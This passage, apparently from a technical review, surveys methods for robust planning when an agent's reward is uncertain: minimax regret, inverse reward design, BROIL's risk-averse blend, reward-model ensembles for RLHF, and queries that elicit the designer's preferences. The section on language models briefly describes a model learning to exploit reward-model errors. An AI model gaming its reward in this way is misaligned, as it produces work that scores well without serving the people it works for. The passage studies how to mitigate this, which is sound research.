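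Regan and Boutilier also tried alternating between the adversary's two choices, finding the best rival for a fixed reward and then the worst reward for that rival. In practice, this did no better than the relaxation. Case A shows how it can stall. If the proposed policy is the short route and the search starts at w = 0, the best rival is the short route itself. Regret against that rival is zero for every w, so the search can stop there without finding the regret of 8 at w = −6.

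### Why the adversary must keep to one utility

Planners often solve ordinary MDPs by dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. This also works for some maximin problems, because the planner can find the worst case at each stage separately. Regan and Boutilier argue that the approach does not seem workable for minimax regret, since it would let the adversary set the rewards independently at each stage. This independence is unrealistic because the designer has only one utility function, even if they are unsure what it is.

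Suppose the robot in case A makes three trips over the same ground, and the designer must fix the routes beforehand. One short trip and two long ones have a maximum regret of 8. If the ground is harmless, the robot misses two shortcuts worth 4 each, and if it is fragile, the short trip loses 8. Three long trips have a maximum regret of 12. If the adversary can choose a new w for each trip, it can make the ground fragile on the short trip and harmless on the long ones, which raises the mixed schedule's apparent regret to 16. Three long trips still have a maximum regret of 12, so a designer who plans against this adversary chooses them over the better mixed schedule.

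Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, limit this power by letting the adversary switch only every n steps. They address a broader problem, in which both the costs and the transition probabilities are uncertain, and represent the uncertainty with a finite set of sample MDPs. Their method solves each sample to find the lowest achievable expected cost from every state. It then assigns each action a penalty equal to the extra expected cost of taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Within one sample, the expected sum of these penalties under a policy equals its regret, because the optimal costs of the intermediate states cancel. The planner chooses behaviour for n steps at a time, and the adversary responds with one sample for those n steps.

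The adversary can always keep the same sample, so the computed regret of a policy is never below its true maximum regret over the samples. A larger n reduces the overestimate. In the example, if each trip counts as one step and the short trip comes first, the mixed schedule has a computed regret of 16 when n is 1, 12 when n is 2 and the correct 8 when n is 3. But for each block of n steps, the planner has to solve a mixed-integer program whose size can grow exponentially with n.

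Rigter and colleagues tested the method on 250 random medical-treatment problems with 140 states, three treatments and 15 samples each. They scaled the results so that the worst method on each problem scored 1. Raising n from 1 to 3, with deterministic choices, reduced the average maximum regret from 0.60 to 0.50 and increased the computing time from 5 to 78 seconds. The improvement was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.63, on 100 new samples that the planner had not optimized for.

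The paper also claimed that the method with n = 1 is exact if the uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of the uncertainty about the others. In his doctoral thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) withdraws this claim and describes the method as an approximation. Exactness can fail because the optimal costs in the sum of charges cancel only if neighbouring steps use the same sample. If the adversary switches samples between steps, the difference between a state's optimal costs under the two samples stays in the total. Independence does not prevent this, because the optimal cost from a state depends on everything that can happen later.

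### Nondominated policies

In 2010, Regan and Boutilier returned to uncertain rewards and replaced the mixed-integer subproblem with a method that uses nondominated policies, meaning those optimal for at least one candidate in the feasible set. In case A, the short and long routes are nondominated and staying put is dominated. In case B, all three are nondominated.

The adversary only needs to consider nondominated policies as rivals to f, because the regret under any candidate reward compares f with the best policy for that reward. If the planner has a complete list of nondominated policies, it can take each one as h and solve a small linear program for the r that maximizes r · h − r · f. The largest of these maxima is the maximum regret of f. On random MDPs with three to seven states and five actions, this method took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version.

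Regan and Boutilier find the list with an algorithm called πWitness, which they adapted from a method for planning when the agent cannot fully observe its state. It starts with the best policy for an arbitrary candidate. For each policy on the list, and each state and action, it considers a changed policy that takes that action once in that state and then continues as before. It uses a linear program to search for a candidate under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If one exists, the algorithm finds the best policy for that candidate and adds it to the list. Regan and Boutilier prove that an incomplete list always has such a change, so the list is complete when the search finds no more.

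In case A, where the choice of route is a single action, the algorithm might start at w = 0 with the short route. The long route is better than the short one by −4 − 2w, which is greatest at w = −6, so the algorithm adds the long route. The long route is always worth 2, so staying put never beats both routes, and the list is complete with two policies.

The running time of πWitness is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, constraints and nondominated policies. The last of these can be enormous. With five actions and ten states there are 5^10, or nearly 10 million, deterministic policies, and in principle a large share of them could be best for some candidate. In practice, the number of reward parameters matters much more than the number of states. When Regan and Boutilier kept a reward based on two features and raised the number of states from 4 to 64, the average number of nondominated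 policies rose only from about 3 to 11. With 64 states and more reward parameters, it grew much faster:

| Reward parameters | Average nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A partial list of policies is often enough. Let ε be the largest gap in value, under any candidate, between the best policy overall and the best listed policy. Regan and Boutilier show that using the partial list understates the minimax regret by at most ε, and that the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most 2ε above the true minimax regret. Suppose the list for case A contains only the long route. Then ε is 4, the value lost at w = 0. The planner chooses the long route and computes a minimax regret of zero, but the true value is 8/3. The long route's maximum regret is 4, which exceeds the true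 minimax regret by 4/3, within the bound of 8.

With 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies brought the average error in the minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took just under two hours, but the planner can do this once in advance. Computing a minimax-regret policy from those 500 policies then took less than 0.4 seconds.

### Updating the list and searching by region

The list can change as the designer reveals more about their preferences. If the designer of case A says they prefer the long route, for example, the short route becomes dominated. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) uses such answers to remove dominated policies and make room for new ones. It also presents an algorithm that tracks ε. Each listed policy is the best on the list in one region of the feasible set, and the shortfall within a region is greatest at a corner.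 The algorithm checks these corners and adds the best policy for the corner with the largest shortfall.

They tested this on a simulated system that prompts people with dementia through everyday tasks, with 3,012 state-action pairs and 12 reward parameters. To keep each regret computation within a second, they used less than 5% of the nondominated policies. With a fixed list of these policies, the bound on regret stopped falling after roughly 40 answers, at about 18% of its initial level. When the planner spent ten seconds updating the list between questions, it found an optimal policy after about 60 answers.

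To find the nondominated policies, Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, start with any candidate, compute its best policy, and derive the inequalities that define the region where this policy remains optimal. They then step across each face of that region, solve the MDP for a candidate on the other side, and repeat until no new regions appear. In case A, a search that starts at w = 0 finds that the short route is optimal down to w = −2, then steps just past that point and finds the long route. The traversal's linear programs do not gain a constraint with every new policy, as those in πWitness do, so its running time is linear in the number of nondominated policies.

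Oh and Kim also tried an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the feasible set. On problems with 64 states, five actions and four reward parameters, it reached an error below 5% in 26 seconds, compared with 243 seconds for πWitness. It got below 1% in 33 seconds, while πWitness did not reach that level within the 20-minute limit. These problems had an average of about 10,700 nondominated policies, while Regan and Boutilier's had about 10 with the same numbers of states and reward parameters. The numbers of states and reward parameters alone are evidently not enough to predict how hard a problem will be.

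### Short lists of candidates

A designer with only a few candidate utilities can avoid the hard subproblem by solving an ordinary MDP for each candidate r to find V(r), then solving one linear program with the constraint V(r) − r · f ≤ δ for every candidate. Because regret is convex in r, the resulting bound also covers every weighted average of the candidates. The same approach works for a polytope of utilities with few corners. Twelve reward parameters, each with its own upper and lower limits, give 4,096 corners. Solving the MDP for all of them in advance is manageable if the MDP is of modest size, although each answer from the designer may create new corners.

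This shortcut assumes that all candidates have the same transitions. If transitions also differ, the same policy has different visitation frequencies under each candidate, and the problem is no longer linear. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers a finite set of MDPs that may differ in their rewards, transitions and starting conditions. It allows only deterministic policies, which rules out mixtures like the one in case A. For learned policies, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines weaker versions of the rule that require neither an exact minimum nor an exact worst case.

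The timings for uncertain rewards come from the hardware and solvers of 2009 to 2012, so a current computer should handle larger problems. But faster hardware helps less as the number of reward parameters grows. In the 64-state tests, going from six parameters to eight made πWitness take almost 70 times as long.

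## Inferring the true utility from the reward the designer wrote

A feasible set doesn't indicate which of its candidate utilities are more likely, but the reward a designer has already written is evidence about this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this evidence to compute a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the candidate utilities given the written reward. They use the term "inverse reward design" for the problem of inferring the true utility from this proxy reward.

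### The proxy as evidence

Inferring the true utility requires a model of how designers choose proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer has a particular training environment in mind, and is more likely to choose a proxy the higher the true utility of the behaviour it produces there. The designer can make mistakes, but small ones are more likely than large ones. The assumption covers only the training environment, and the same proxy may produce terrible behaviour elsewhere.

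Let r be a candidate for the true utility and r̂ the proxy. Let f(r̂) be the average counts, such as steps and arrivals, that an agent optimising r̂ produces in the training environment. The probability that a designer with true utility r writes r̂ is then

P(r̂ | r) = exp(β r · f(r̂)) / Z(r)

The product r · f(r̂) is the true value of the behaviour the proxy produces. The constant β measures the designer's skill. If β is zero, every proxy is equally likely, and as it grows the designer becomes almost certain to write one of the best proxies. Dividing by Z(r), the sum of exp(β r · f(r′)) over every proxy r′ the designer could have written, makes the probabilities add up to one. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of r is proportional to P(r) × P(r̂ | r), where the prior P(r) is the probability of r before anyone has seen the proxy.

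Suppose the designer in case B tests the robot on plain dirt, 4 steps from the target, and can write one of two proxies. The first sends the robot to the target, which has a true utility of g − 4, and the second leaves it where it is, which has a true utility of 0. Let β be 1. If g is 4, both behaviours are worth 0, so the designer is equally likely to write either proxy. If g is 10, the trip is worth 6, and the probability that the designer writes the first proxy is e^6/(e^6 + 1), or 99.8%. Observing the first proxy therefore about doubles the odds of g = 10 relative to g = 4.

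The weight w on unfamiliar ground has no effect on this calculation. The training map has no such ground, so every behaviour has a count of zero for it, and w is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z. The posterior for w is therefore the same as the prior, whatever weight the designer wrote for unfamiliar ground, even if they forgot about it and left the weight at zero.

Suppose the training map offers the two routes of case A, where g is 10, and the designer writes a proxy that sends the robot the short way. If the only alternative was a proxy that sends it the long way, the designer's choice is almost 3,000 times as likely when w is 0 as when w is −6, so the posterior strongly favours harmless ground. That is reasonable if the designer watched the robot cross the unfamiliar cells and was content. If the designer also overlooked those cells in training, the posterior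 gives almost no probability to the true value of w.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as a random variable, but assumes that the proxy reward is conditionally independent of the environment given the true reward. Under that assumption, a zero weight on a type of terrain would be equally informative about the true reward whether or not the designer had ever seen that terrain.

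### The normalising constant

Z is easy to compute when there are two proxies. In general there are infinitely many proxies, and each term requires solving a planning problem, because f(r′) describes the behaviour of an agent that optimises r′.

Leaving Z out would distort the posterior, because Z differs between candidates. In the plain-dirt example, the numerator is about 403 for g = 10 and 1 for g = 4, so without Z the proxy would favor g = 10 by 403 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. A candidate that assigns high values to everything would look probable for that reason alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their model to the way people understand language. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, the meaning of a proxy depends on what else the designer could have written.

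Inverse Reward Design tests two approximations to the sum over possible proxies. Sample-Z draws a finite set of alternative proxies, plans for each one, and sums over the resulting behaviours. It helped to include the behaviour that is best for the candidate r itself. MaxEnt-Z replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the trajectories the robot could follow in the training environment, and raises that sum to the power β.

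MaxEnt-Z turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the proxy reward, treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers which rewards would explain it. β is larger for a more skilful designer.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world with four types of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The true utility favours reaching the target quickly and penalises grass and lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass.

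In the side-effect variant, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain. The weight on lava makes no difference in training, so the posterior for it stays wide.

In the broken-sensor variant, the robot has two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. Both sensors give the same readings for every cell in training, so a proxy based on either one produces the same behaviour. On the test maps, one sensor registers lava as grass and the other registers it as a target. A robot that optimises the proxy literally may therefore drive onto lava to collect the reward for a target. The posterior gives similar probability to rewards based on either sensor, so a cautious robot heads for a cell that both sensors identify as a target.

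The remaining two variants are harder because nobody has built a feature for lava. The robot observes 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer intends a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation variant, the designer fits a linear function to 1,000 sample observations of these three terrains. In the classifier variant, the designer trains a classifier to label each cell as one of the three and attaches the rewards to the labels. Both procedures give lava cells an arbitrary reward.

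The experimenters measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava, which the paper charts without stating percentages. With separate terrain features, the robot that planned cautiously with the posterior reliably avoided the problems and did much better than a robot that optimised the proxy. The results with raw observations were similar. The prior contained rewards that penalised lava indirectly, through the 50 numbers, and these were as likely as the reward the designer had specified.

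All the methods did much worse with the classifier. A map has many cells, so the classifier was quite likely to label at least one lava cell as a target, and a robot that optimised the proxy would then head for it. Inverse reward design did worse because the proxy was defined on the labels, while the candidate rewards were linear functions of the raw observations. Inference required finding a linear reward that explained behaviour based on the labels and estimating how uncertain that reward was.

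These experiments are encouraging about omissions, since the designer never mentioned lava in any variant. But the designer was simulated, and the measure, the share of runs that touched lava, was generous. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score, so the measure does not show how often a cautious robot failed to reach its target.

### Why the posterior does not make an agent cautious

A robot that maximises expected value over any distribution of utilities behaves as if the mean reward were certain, so a posterior alone does not change how much risk it takes. If the prior on lava's weight is centred on zero and training provides no evidence about lava, the mean weight is zero, and the robot drives through lava as if the designer had been right to leave it out of the reward.

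In the robot example with g fixed at 7, w has a 10% chance of being −6 and a 90% chance of being 0. The short route is worth −9 if the ground is fragile (w = −6) and 3 if it is harmless (w = 0), so its expected value is 1.8. As before, that is enough for the robot to take it.

The mean reward can replace the whole distribution only if the robot will get no more evidence before it commits to a plan. If the robot could learn w first, it would take the short route on harmless ground and stay at home otherwise, for an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Learning w is worth up to 0.9 to a robot that keeps the whole distribution, but a robot that treats the mean weight of −0.6 as certain would assign it no value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the posterior to choose follow-up questions for the designer will be key to dealing with misspecified rewards. When nobody is available to answer,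 the robot's caution has to come from its decision rule.

### Worst cases and reference points

To make the robot cautious, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it sample rewards from the posterior and follow the trajectory whose value is highest under the worst reward in the sample. The robot can pick the worst reward once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step.

Suppose a trajectory crosses one cell of ice and one of mud, both new to the robot. One sampled reward puts −6 on ice and 0 on mud, and another does the reverse. The worst case for the whole trajectory is −6, but taking the worst reward at each step gives −12, which is lower than the total under any sampled reward. Choosing the worst reward separately at each step lets the adversary switch rewards within a trajectory, which is as unrealistic as letting it change the value of w between trips.

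Yet the per-step rule worked substantially better in Lavaland, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because their inference was approximate. The posterior may well include rewards that penalise both ice and mud, but a limited sample can miss them. The per-step rule makes up for such gaps by letting the adversary use a different sampled reward for each type of terrain, whereas the whole-trajectory rule needs a single reward that penalises all of them.

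Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. The zero of each feature is usually arbitrary, and moving it can add a constant to every trajectory's value. This constant can differ between candidates, which can change a maximin choice. Suppose the sample in case B contains only two candidates, one with g = 10 and w = 0 and the other with g = 4 and w = −6. The table shows each option's worst value after subtracting the value of a reference under the same candidate.

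| Reference | Short route | Long route | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying put | −12 | −4 | 0 |
| Long route | −8 | 0 | −2 |
| Short route | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| Best option for each candidate | −12 | −4 | −6 |

In the first three rows, the rule selects the reference. An option always scores 0 against itself, so another option can replace the reference only by doing better under every candidate. The last row lists the negative of each maximum regret, so minimax regret is a form of worst-case planning that uses each candidate's best policy as the reference.

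Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three references. The first gives the robot's initial state a value of zero under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay where it is when the rewards disagree widely. The second subtracts the value of the average behaviour that the proxy produced in training. The third subtracts the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all trajectory values, which is close to the best value when one trajectory is much better than the rest. In the example, this logarithm is 6.02 for the first candidate, whose best value is 6, so the third reference comes close to minimax regret.

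The average training behaviour worked best as the reference. They think this was because the test maps were similar to the training map, so the robot could usually find a trajectory much like one it could have followed in training. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that any such rule makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good as well as those that are bad, so it would drive around a giant pot of gold. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) reduces this problem by continuing the inference after deployment. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches, and a person indicates which of several reward functions produces the best behavior in each one. The robot can then gather evidence about features that were absent in training, and it plans cautiously in the meantime. Liampas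 tested this only in 12-by-12 grid worlds.

### Blending the average with the worst cases

The mean ignores the risk of fragile ground, and the worst case ignores how unlikely it is. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, or BROIL, let the designer choose a point in between. Their policy maximises

λ × (expected value) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where λ is between 0 and 1, and CVaR is the average value over the worst given fraction of outcomes. An outcome here is the policy's expected value under one candidate utility, so the risk comes from not knowing the utility and not from chance events along the way.

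With g again at 7 and a 10% chance that w is −6, half of the worst 20% of outcomes for the short route are −9 and the other half are 3, the next-worst outcome, so the CVaR is −3. The blend is then 1.8λ − 3(1 − λ), or 4.8λ − 3. Staying put is worth 0 whatever w is, so the robot takes the short route only if λ is above 0.625.

The robot's decision also depends on the fraction chosen. Over the worst 10%, the CVaR of the short route is −9, and the robot sets out only if λ is above 0.83. Value at risk, an older measure, is just the outcome at the boundary of the tail. With a tail of 20%, that outcome is 3, and it would still be 3 if fragile ground made the trip worth −9,000.

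For computation, Brown and colleagues use a formula that works for any list of candidates with probabilities:

CVaR = max over σ of [σ − E(max(0, σ − X)) / (1 − α)]

X is the policy's value under a random candidate, and α is a confidence level, so the worst 20% corresponds to α = 0.8. For the short route, the best σ is 3. The average shortfall below 3 is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. Dividing this by 1 − α = 0.2 gives 6, and 3 − 6 is −3, as before.

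This formula lets a planner choose σ and the visitation frequencies together in one linear program. It avoids the mixed-integer search that minimax regret needed, because the candidates are a finite sample and the program does not have to find a rival policy for each one. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Getting the sample can be harder, since Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning typically solves an MDP repeatedly.

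In one experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace parts in ageing machines. Neglecting a machine was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive, especially for old machines. With λ at 1, the best policy never replaced anything. With λ at 0 and CVaR taken over the worst 1%, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values gave up a little expected value for a large improvement in CVaR.

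The reference point matters here too. Brown and colleagues offer a version that applies the same blend to the policy's margin over a reference policy, a known policy the designer considers acceptable, such as an expert's. They call this margin "baseline regret", although it compares the policy with the reference policy rather than with the best policy for each candidate.

They compared the versions on a grid of white and red cells. A demonstrator left the grid through white cells but never visited the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red ones. With λ at 0, the version without a reference took a shortcut through a red cell. Some of the worst sampled rewards penalised white cells nearly as heavily as red ones, so a long detour also led to a low score. The version with a reference avoided red cells, because under a reward that heavily penalised them, entering one would have put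 the robot's score far below that of the demonstrator, who had never entered one.

### Learning cautious policies by trial

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapts BROIL to policy-gradient learning, which improves a policy by small adjustments after trial runs. In each round, the algorithm scores the same runs under every sampled reward, finds the rewards under which the current policy does worst, and gives them extra weight in the next adjustment. When λ is 1, the extra weight disappears and the algorithm optimises the mean reward. Scoring the runs several times takes more computation but no additional trial runs.

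In a test that closely resembles the routing example, a simulated robot could reach its goal through grey regions that were slightly beneficial on average but had a 5% chance of being disastrous. It drove straight through them when λ was high and took a longer path around them when λ was low. Learning could become unstable when λ was near 0. At λ = 0, the robot did worse on both the average and the tail than at λ = 0.2, because the updates concentrated too heavily on a few bad candidates.

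Javed and colleagues also compared the blend with Bayesian REX, which infers a posterior from preferences between demonstrations and optimises its mean. Their own method infers its posterior in the same way, so the comparison shows the effect of the decision rule.

| Task and measure | Mean reward | Blend with CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Rubbish robot: pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Rubbish robot: steps in forbidden region | 1.2 | 0.1 |
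| Robot arm: steps in uncertain region | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Robot arm: steps at target | 94.5 | 102.0 |

The rubbish robot learned from only three preferences, in which being in the permitted white region correlated with good behaviour. The mean reward therefore gave being there about as much weight as picking up rubbish, so the robot could do well under it without collecting much. But many candidate rewards in the posterior gave the white region a negative weight. A robot that hedged against these had to collect rubbish, which made it more useful as well as safer.

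The robot arm faced the lava problem. The uncertain region never appeared near the goal in the demonstrations, and its weight in the posterior ranged from −1 to 1. The mean happened to be positive, so the arm that optimised the mean often entered the region. The arm that used the blend stayed out and spent slightly more time at the target, but that difference means little because the results come from three training runs and vary a lot.

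Javed and colleagues reported that the best value of λ for the rubbish robot was 0.8, and they used 0.15 for the arm. Tuning λ this way requires measuring true performance, which is difficult for a designer who is unsure of their own utility.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer and then serves as the proxy reward. The language model may learn to produce responses that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. One remedy is to train several reward models and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree.

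*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining the scores of the reward models in an ensemble. Averaging is not cautious, because one model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average enough for the language model to exploit the error. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model does not overrate the response, but it can reduce performance. The third method subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models' scores from their average. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) instead uses a blend much like BROIL's, giving weight λ to performance under a main reward model and 1 − λ to worst-case performance over a set of rewards.

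Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three ensemble rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards but pays a price for departing from the original distribution. If τ sets the price, the resulting score for a response is

−τ log E[exp(−r / τ)]

When the penalty τ for changing the distribution is very high, the adversary changes nothing and the score is the mean reward. As τ approaches zero, the score approaches the lowest reward. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the score is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is the variance rule.

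The short route is an example of a distribution that is far from normal. Its value is 3 with 90% probability and −9 with 10% probability, so the variance is 12.96.

| τ | Exact score | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −6.7 | −4.7 |
| 0.5 | −7.8 | −11.2 |

At τ = 5, the robot stays home under the exact score but goes out under the variance rule. The variance rule does not distinguish a small chance of disaster from an equally large spread in the other direction, and omissions are likely to produce the former. At τ = 0.5 the error reverses, and the rule scores the route below −9, its worst possible value. Hahami and colleagues point out this second error but still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five models,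 even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71%.

The paper also confirms that caution comes from the decision rule. A standard Bayesian treatment of the same problem gives the same formula with the signs reversed, τ log E[exp(r / τ)], which raises the score of an uncertain response. At τ = 5, the short route would score 2.5, well above its mean. The paper is purely theoretical, so it does not establish which rule works best in practice.

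All these rules depend on the reward models disagreeing where they are wrong. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concludes that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but don't eliminate it. Hahami and colleagues cite the same paper for the point that models in an ensemble can share failure modes. If every model overrates long answers, for example, their scores for a long answer vary little, and even the lowest is too high.

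### What the prior has to include

Bayesian inference can only redistribute probability among the utilities in the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method cannot do well unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their rewards are linear in the features, and they suggest that the method would probably fail if the robot perceived terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a linear reward that penalises red lava and green grass must also penalise a yellow target, and no amount of evidence would lead the robot to the true reward.

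The model of the designer can also be wrong, since it assumes that errors are independent and are less likely the worse their effects in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned to study designers with systematic biases and to test the method with human subjects. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety, because its policies are robust only to the agent's uncertainty over the rewards it has learned to represent. Researchers disagree about how much protection these methods offer when the correct hypothesis is not among those considered.

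A prior can account for a hazard without naming it. In the raw-observation variant of Lavaland, lava produced different numbers from the other terrains, and this was enough because some candidate rewards penalised those numbers. But if the delivery robot's sensors gave the same readings for fragile ground and dirt, every candidate reward based on those readings would value the two equally, and even the most cautious rule would send the robot across the fragile ground.

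## Asking the designer the questions that matter

A designer who cannot put a number on fragile ground may still be able to answer a simple question about it. Each answer shrinks the feasible set or shifts the posterior, but takes some of the designer's time. Many answers would not change what the robot does, so the aim is to ask the few questions whose answers would. Maximum regret helps identify them because it measures how much utility the robot could still lose because of the remaining uncertainty.

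### Bound queries

Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, which have the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?" A yes raises the lower limit on that reward to b, and a no lowers the upper limit to b. The designer can answer without producing a number, by comparing a certain outcome with one that depends on chance. Decision analysts call this comparison a standard gamble. To decide whether w is at least −3, for example, the designer could choose between having the robot cross one unfamiliar cell and tossing a fair coin that makes the robot walk six extra steps if it lands heads. The toss has an expected reward of −3, so a designer who prefers the cell has a w above −3.

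If the robot in case A must take one route outright, the long route has the smallest maximum regret, 4. The table shows the effect of asking the designer one question.

| Question | If yes | If no | Largest remaining regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 |
| Is w at least −3? | Short route, regret up to 2 | Long route, no regret | 2 |
| Is w at least −2? | Short route, no regret | Long route, no regret | 0 |

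The routes are equally good at w = −2, so the answer to a question about that value shows which is better, even though a no leaves w anywhere between −6 and −2. A question about −3 halves the range of w, but after a yes either route could still be better. If w is very close to −2 and the designer keeps answering questions about midpoints, each answer only halves the maximum regret.

### Choosing which reward to ask about

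Finding the best question this way means computing the minimax regret after every possible answer, which is slow when there are hundreds of rewards. Regan and Boutilier use two faster rules. The "halve the largest gap" rule selects the reward with the widest range between its limits. The "current solution" rule does the same after multiplying each range by a visitation frequency. This is how often the current minimax-regret policy, or the rival policy that gives it the most regret, takes that action in that state, whichever is higher. Under both rules, the question is about the midpoint of the selected range.

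Suppose the map in case A also has a pond, which the designer values at between −50 and 0 per cell and which no sensible route crosses. If each question halves the largest gap, the designer would answer four questions about the pond before reaching w, whose range is only 6 wide. Under the current solution rule, the pond scores zero because neither the long route nor its rival, the short route, crosses it. The score for w is 12, its range of 6 multiplied by the short route's two unfamiliar cells.

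Neither rule optimizes the threshold. In case B, again assuming the robot must take one option outright, asking about the midpoint of either range may leave the maximum regret at 4, but asking whether w is at least −1.5 guarantees that it falls to 3.

Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random problems with 50 rewards each, computing a policy after every answer by minimax regret or by maximin. With minimax regret and the current solution rule, the maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which proved the policy optimal. The policy was already near-optimal after fewer than 50, and the later questions were needed only to prove it. At the end, the total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its original value. The rule had selected no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few important ones. Halving the largest gap reduced the total width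 to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

Minimax regret combined with the current solution rule did better than the maximin versions at raising the worst-case value, except in the first few questions. Maximin policies optimise that value directly, but they led to less informative questions.

In the server allocation problem, answering each question takes a lot of computation because a server has to run its own optimisation and simulation. Maximum regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. Those questions covered about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with just over 68% when maximin policies guided the same rule.

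In all these tests, a program answered from a known true reward and never made a mistake. Real designers are sometimes unsure, and Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a statement that the reward is within some tolerance of b. If the designer in case A cannot tell whether w is at least −2, and the tolerance is 0.5, then w lies between −2.5 and −1.5 and either route has a maximum regret of 1. A wrong answer does more damage. If w is −6 and the designer answers that it is at least −2, the computed maximum regret is zero, but the robot loses 8 on every trip. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

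Designers can also confuse reward with long-term value when answering bound queries, since these cover one state and action at a time. Comparing whole policies would avoid this but is demanding. Regan and Boutilier suggest summarizing each policy by counting the relevant events, much like the columns of arrivals, steps and unfamiliar cells in the routing example.

Structure in the reward can reduce the number of questions further. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) develop questioning rules for rewards that are sums of separate terms, one for each attribute or small group of attributes. If a state has ten attributes with four possible values each, and each attribute has its own term, there are about a million combinations but only 40 numbers to learn. One answer about a term applies to every state that shares it, just as one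 answer about w applies to every route over unfamiliar ground. They also give exact and approximate algorithms for computing robust policies for these rewards, and evaluate the methods on problems in computing resources and assistive technology. The reduction in questions depends on the terms being independent. If fragile ground matters much more when it is wet, for instance, separate terms for fragility and wetness will misstate the reward.

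### Asking about side effects

Designers may find it easier to say what a robot is allowed to disturb than to assign a penalty to every disturbance. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers an agent that has a reward for its task but does not fully know which features of the world it may change, such as the cleanliness of a carpet or the position of a box. The agent knows that some features are free to change and others are locked, and it treats every unknown feature as locked until the user gives permission. It finds the best policy within these limits by solving a linear program over visitation frequencies, with the frequency set to zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

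The agent may interrupt the user once, to ask about k unknown features. Suppose it has to turn off a switch and has four plans:

| Plan | Unknown features it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Move the box and open the door | Box, door | 9 |
| Go round the box and open the door | Door | 6 |
| Take the known safe route | None | 2 |

If the agent can ask about only one feature, it should ask about the carpet. At worst, the carpet is locked and the door is free, so the agent takes the safe route, worth 2, when asking about the door would have let it take a route worth 6, a regret of 4. Asking about the door risks a regret of 8, because the carpet may be free. If the agent can ask about two features, it should ask about the carpet and the door, which limits its regret to 3. At worst, only the carpet is locked, so the agent takes the route around the box, worth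 6, when asking about the box and the door would have let it take a route worth 9.

In general, the maximum regret of a query Q is

MR(Q) = max over h of [V(h) − V(best policy that changes only the unknown features in both Q and h)]

Here V is a policy's value and h ranges over policies that change at most k unknown features. An imaginary adversary picks h, then makes free the features that h changes and locks the rest. The formula compares a query with others of the same size, so it does not count gains that need more than k permissions.

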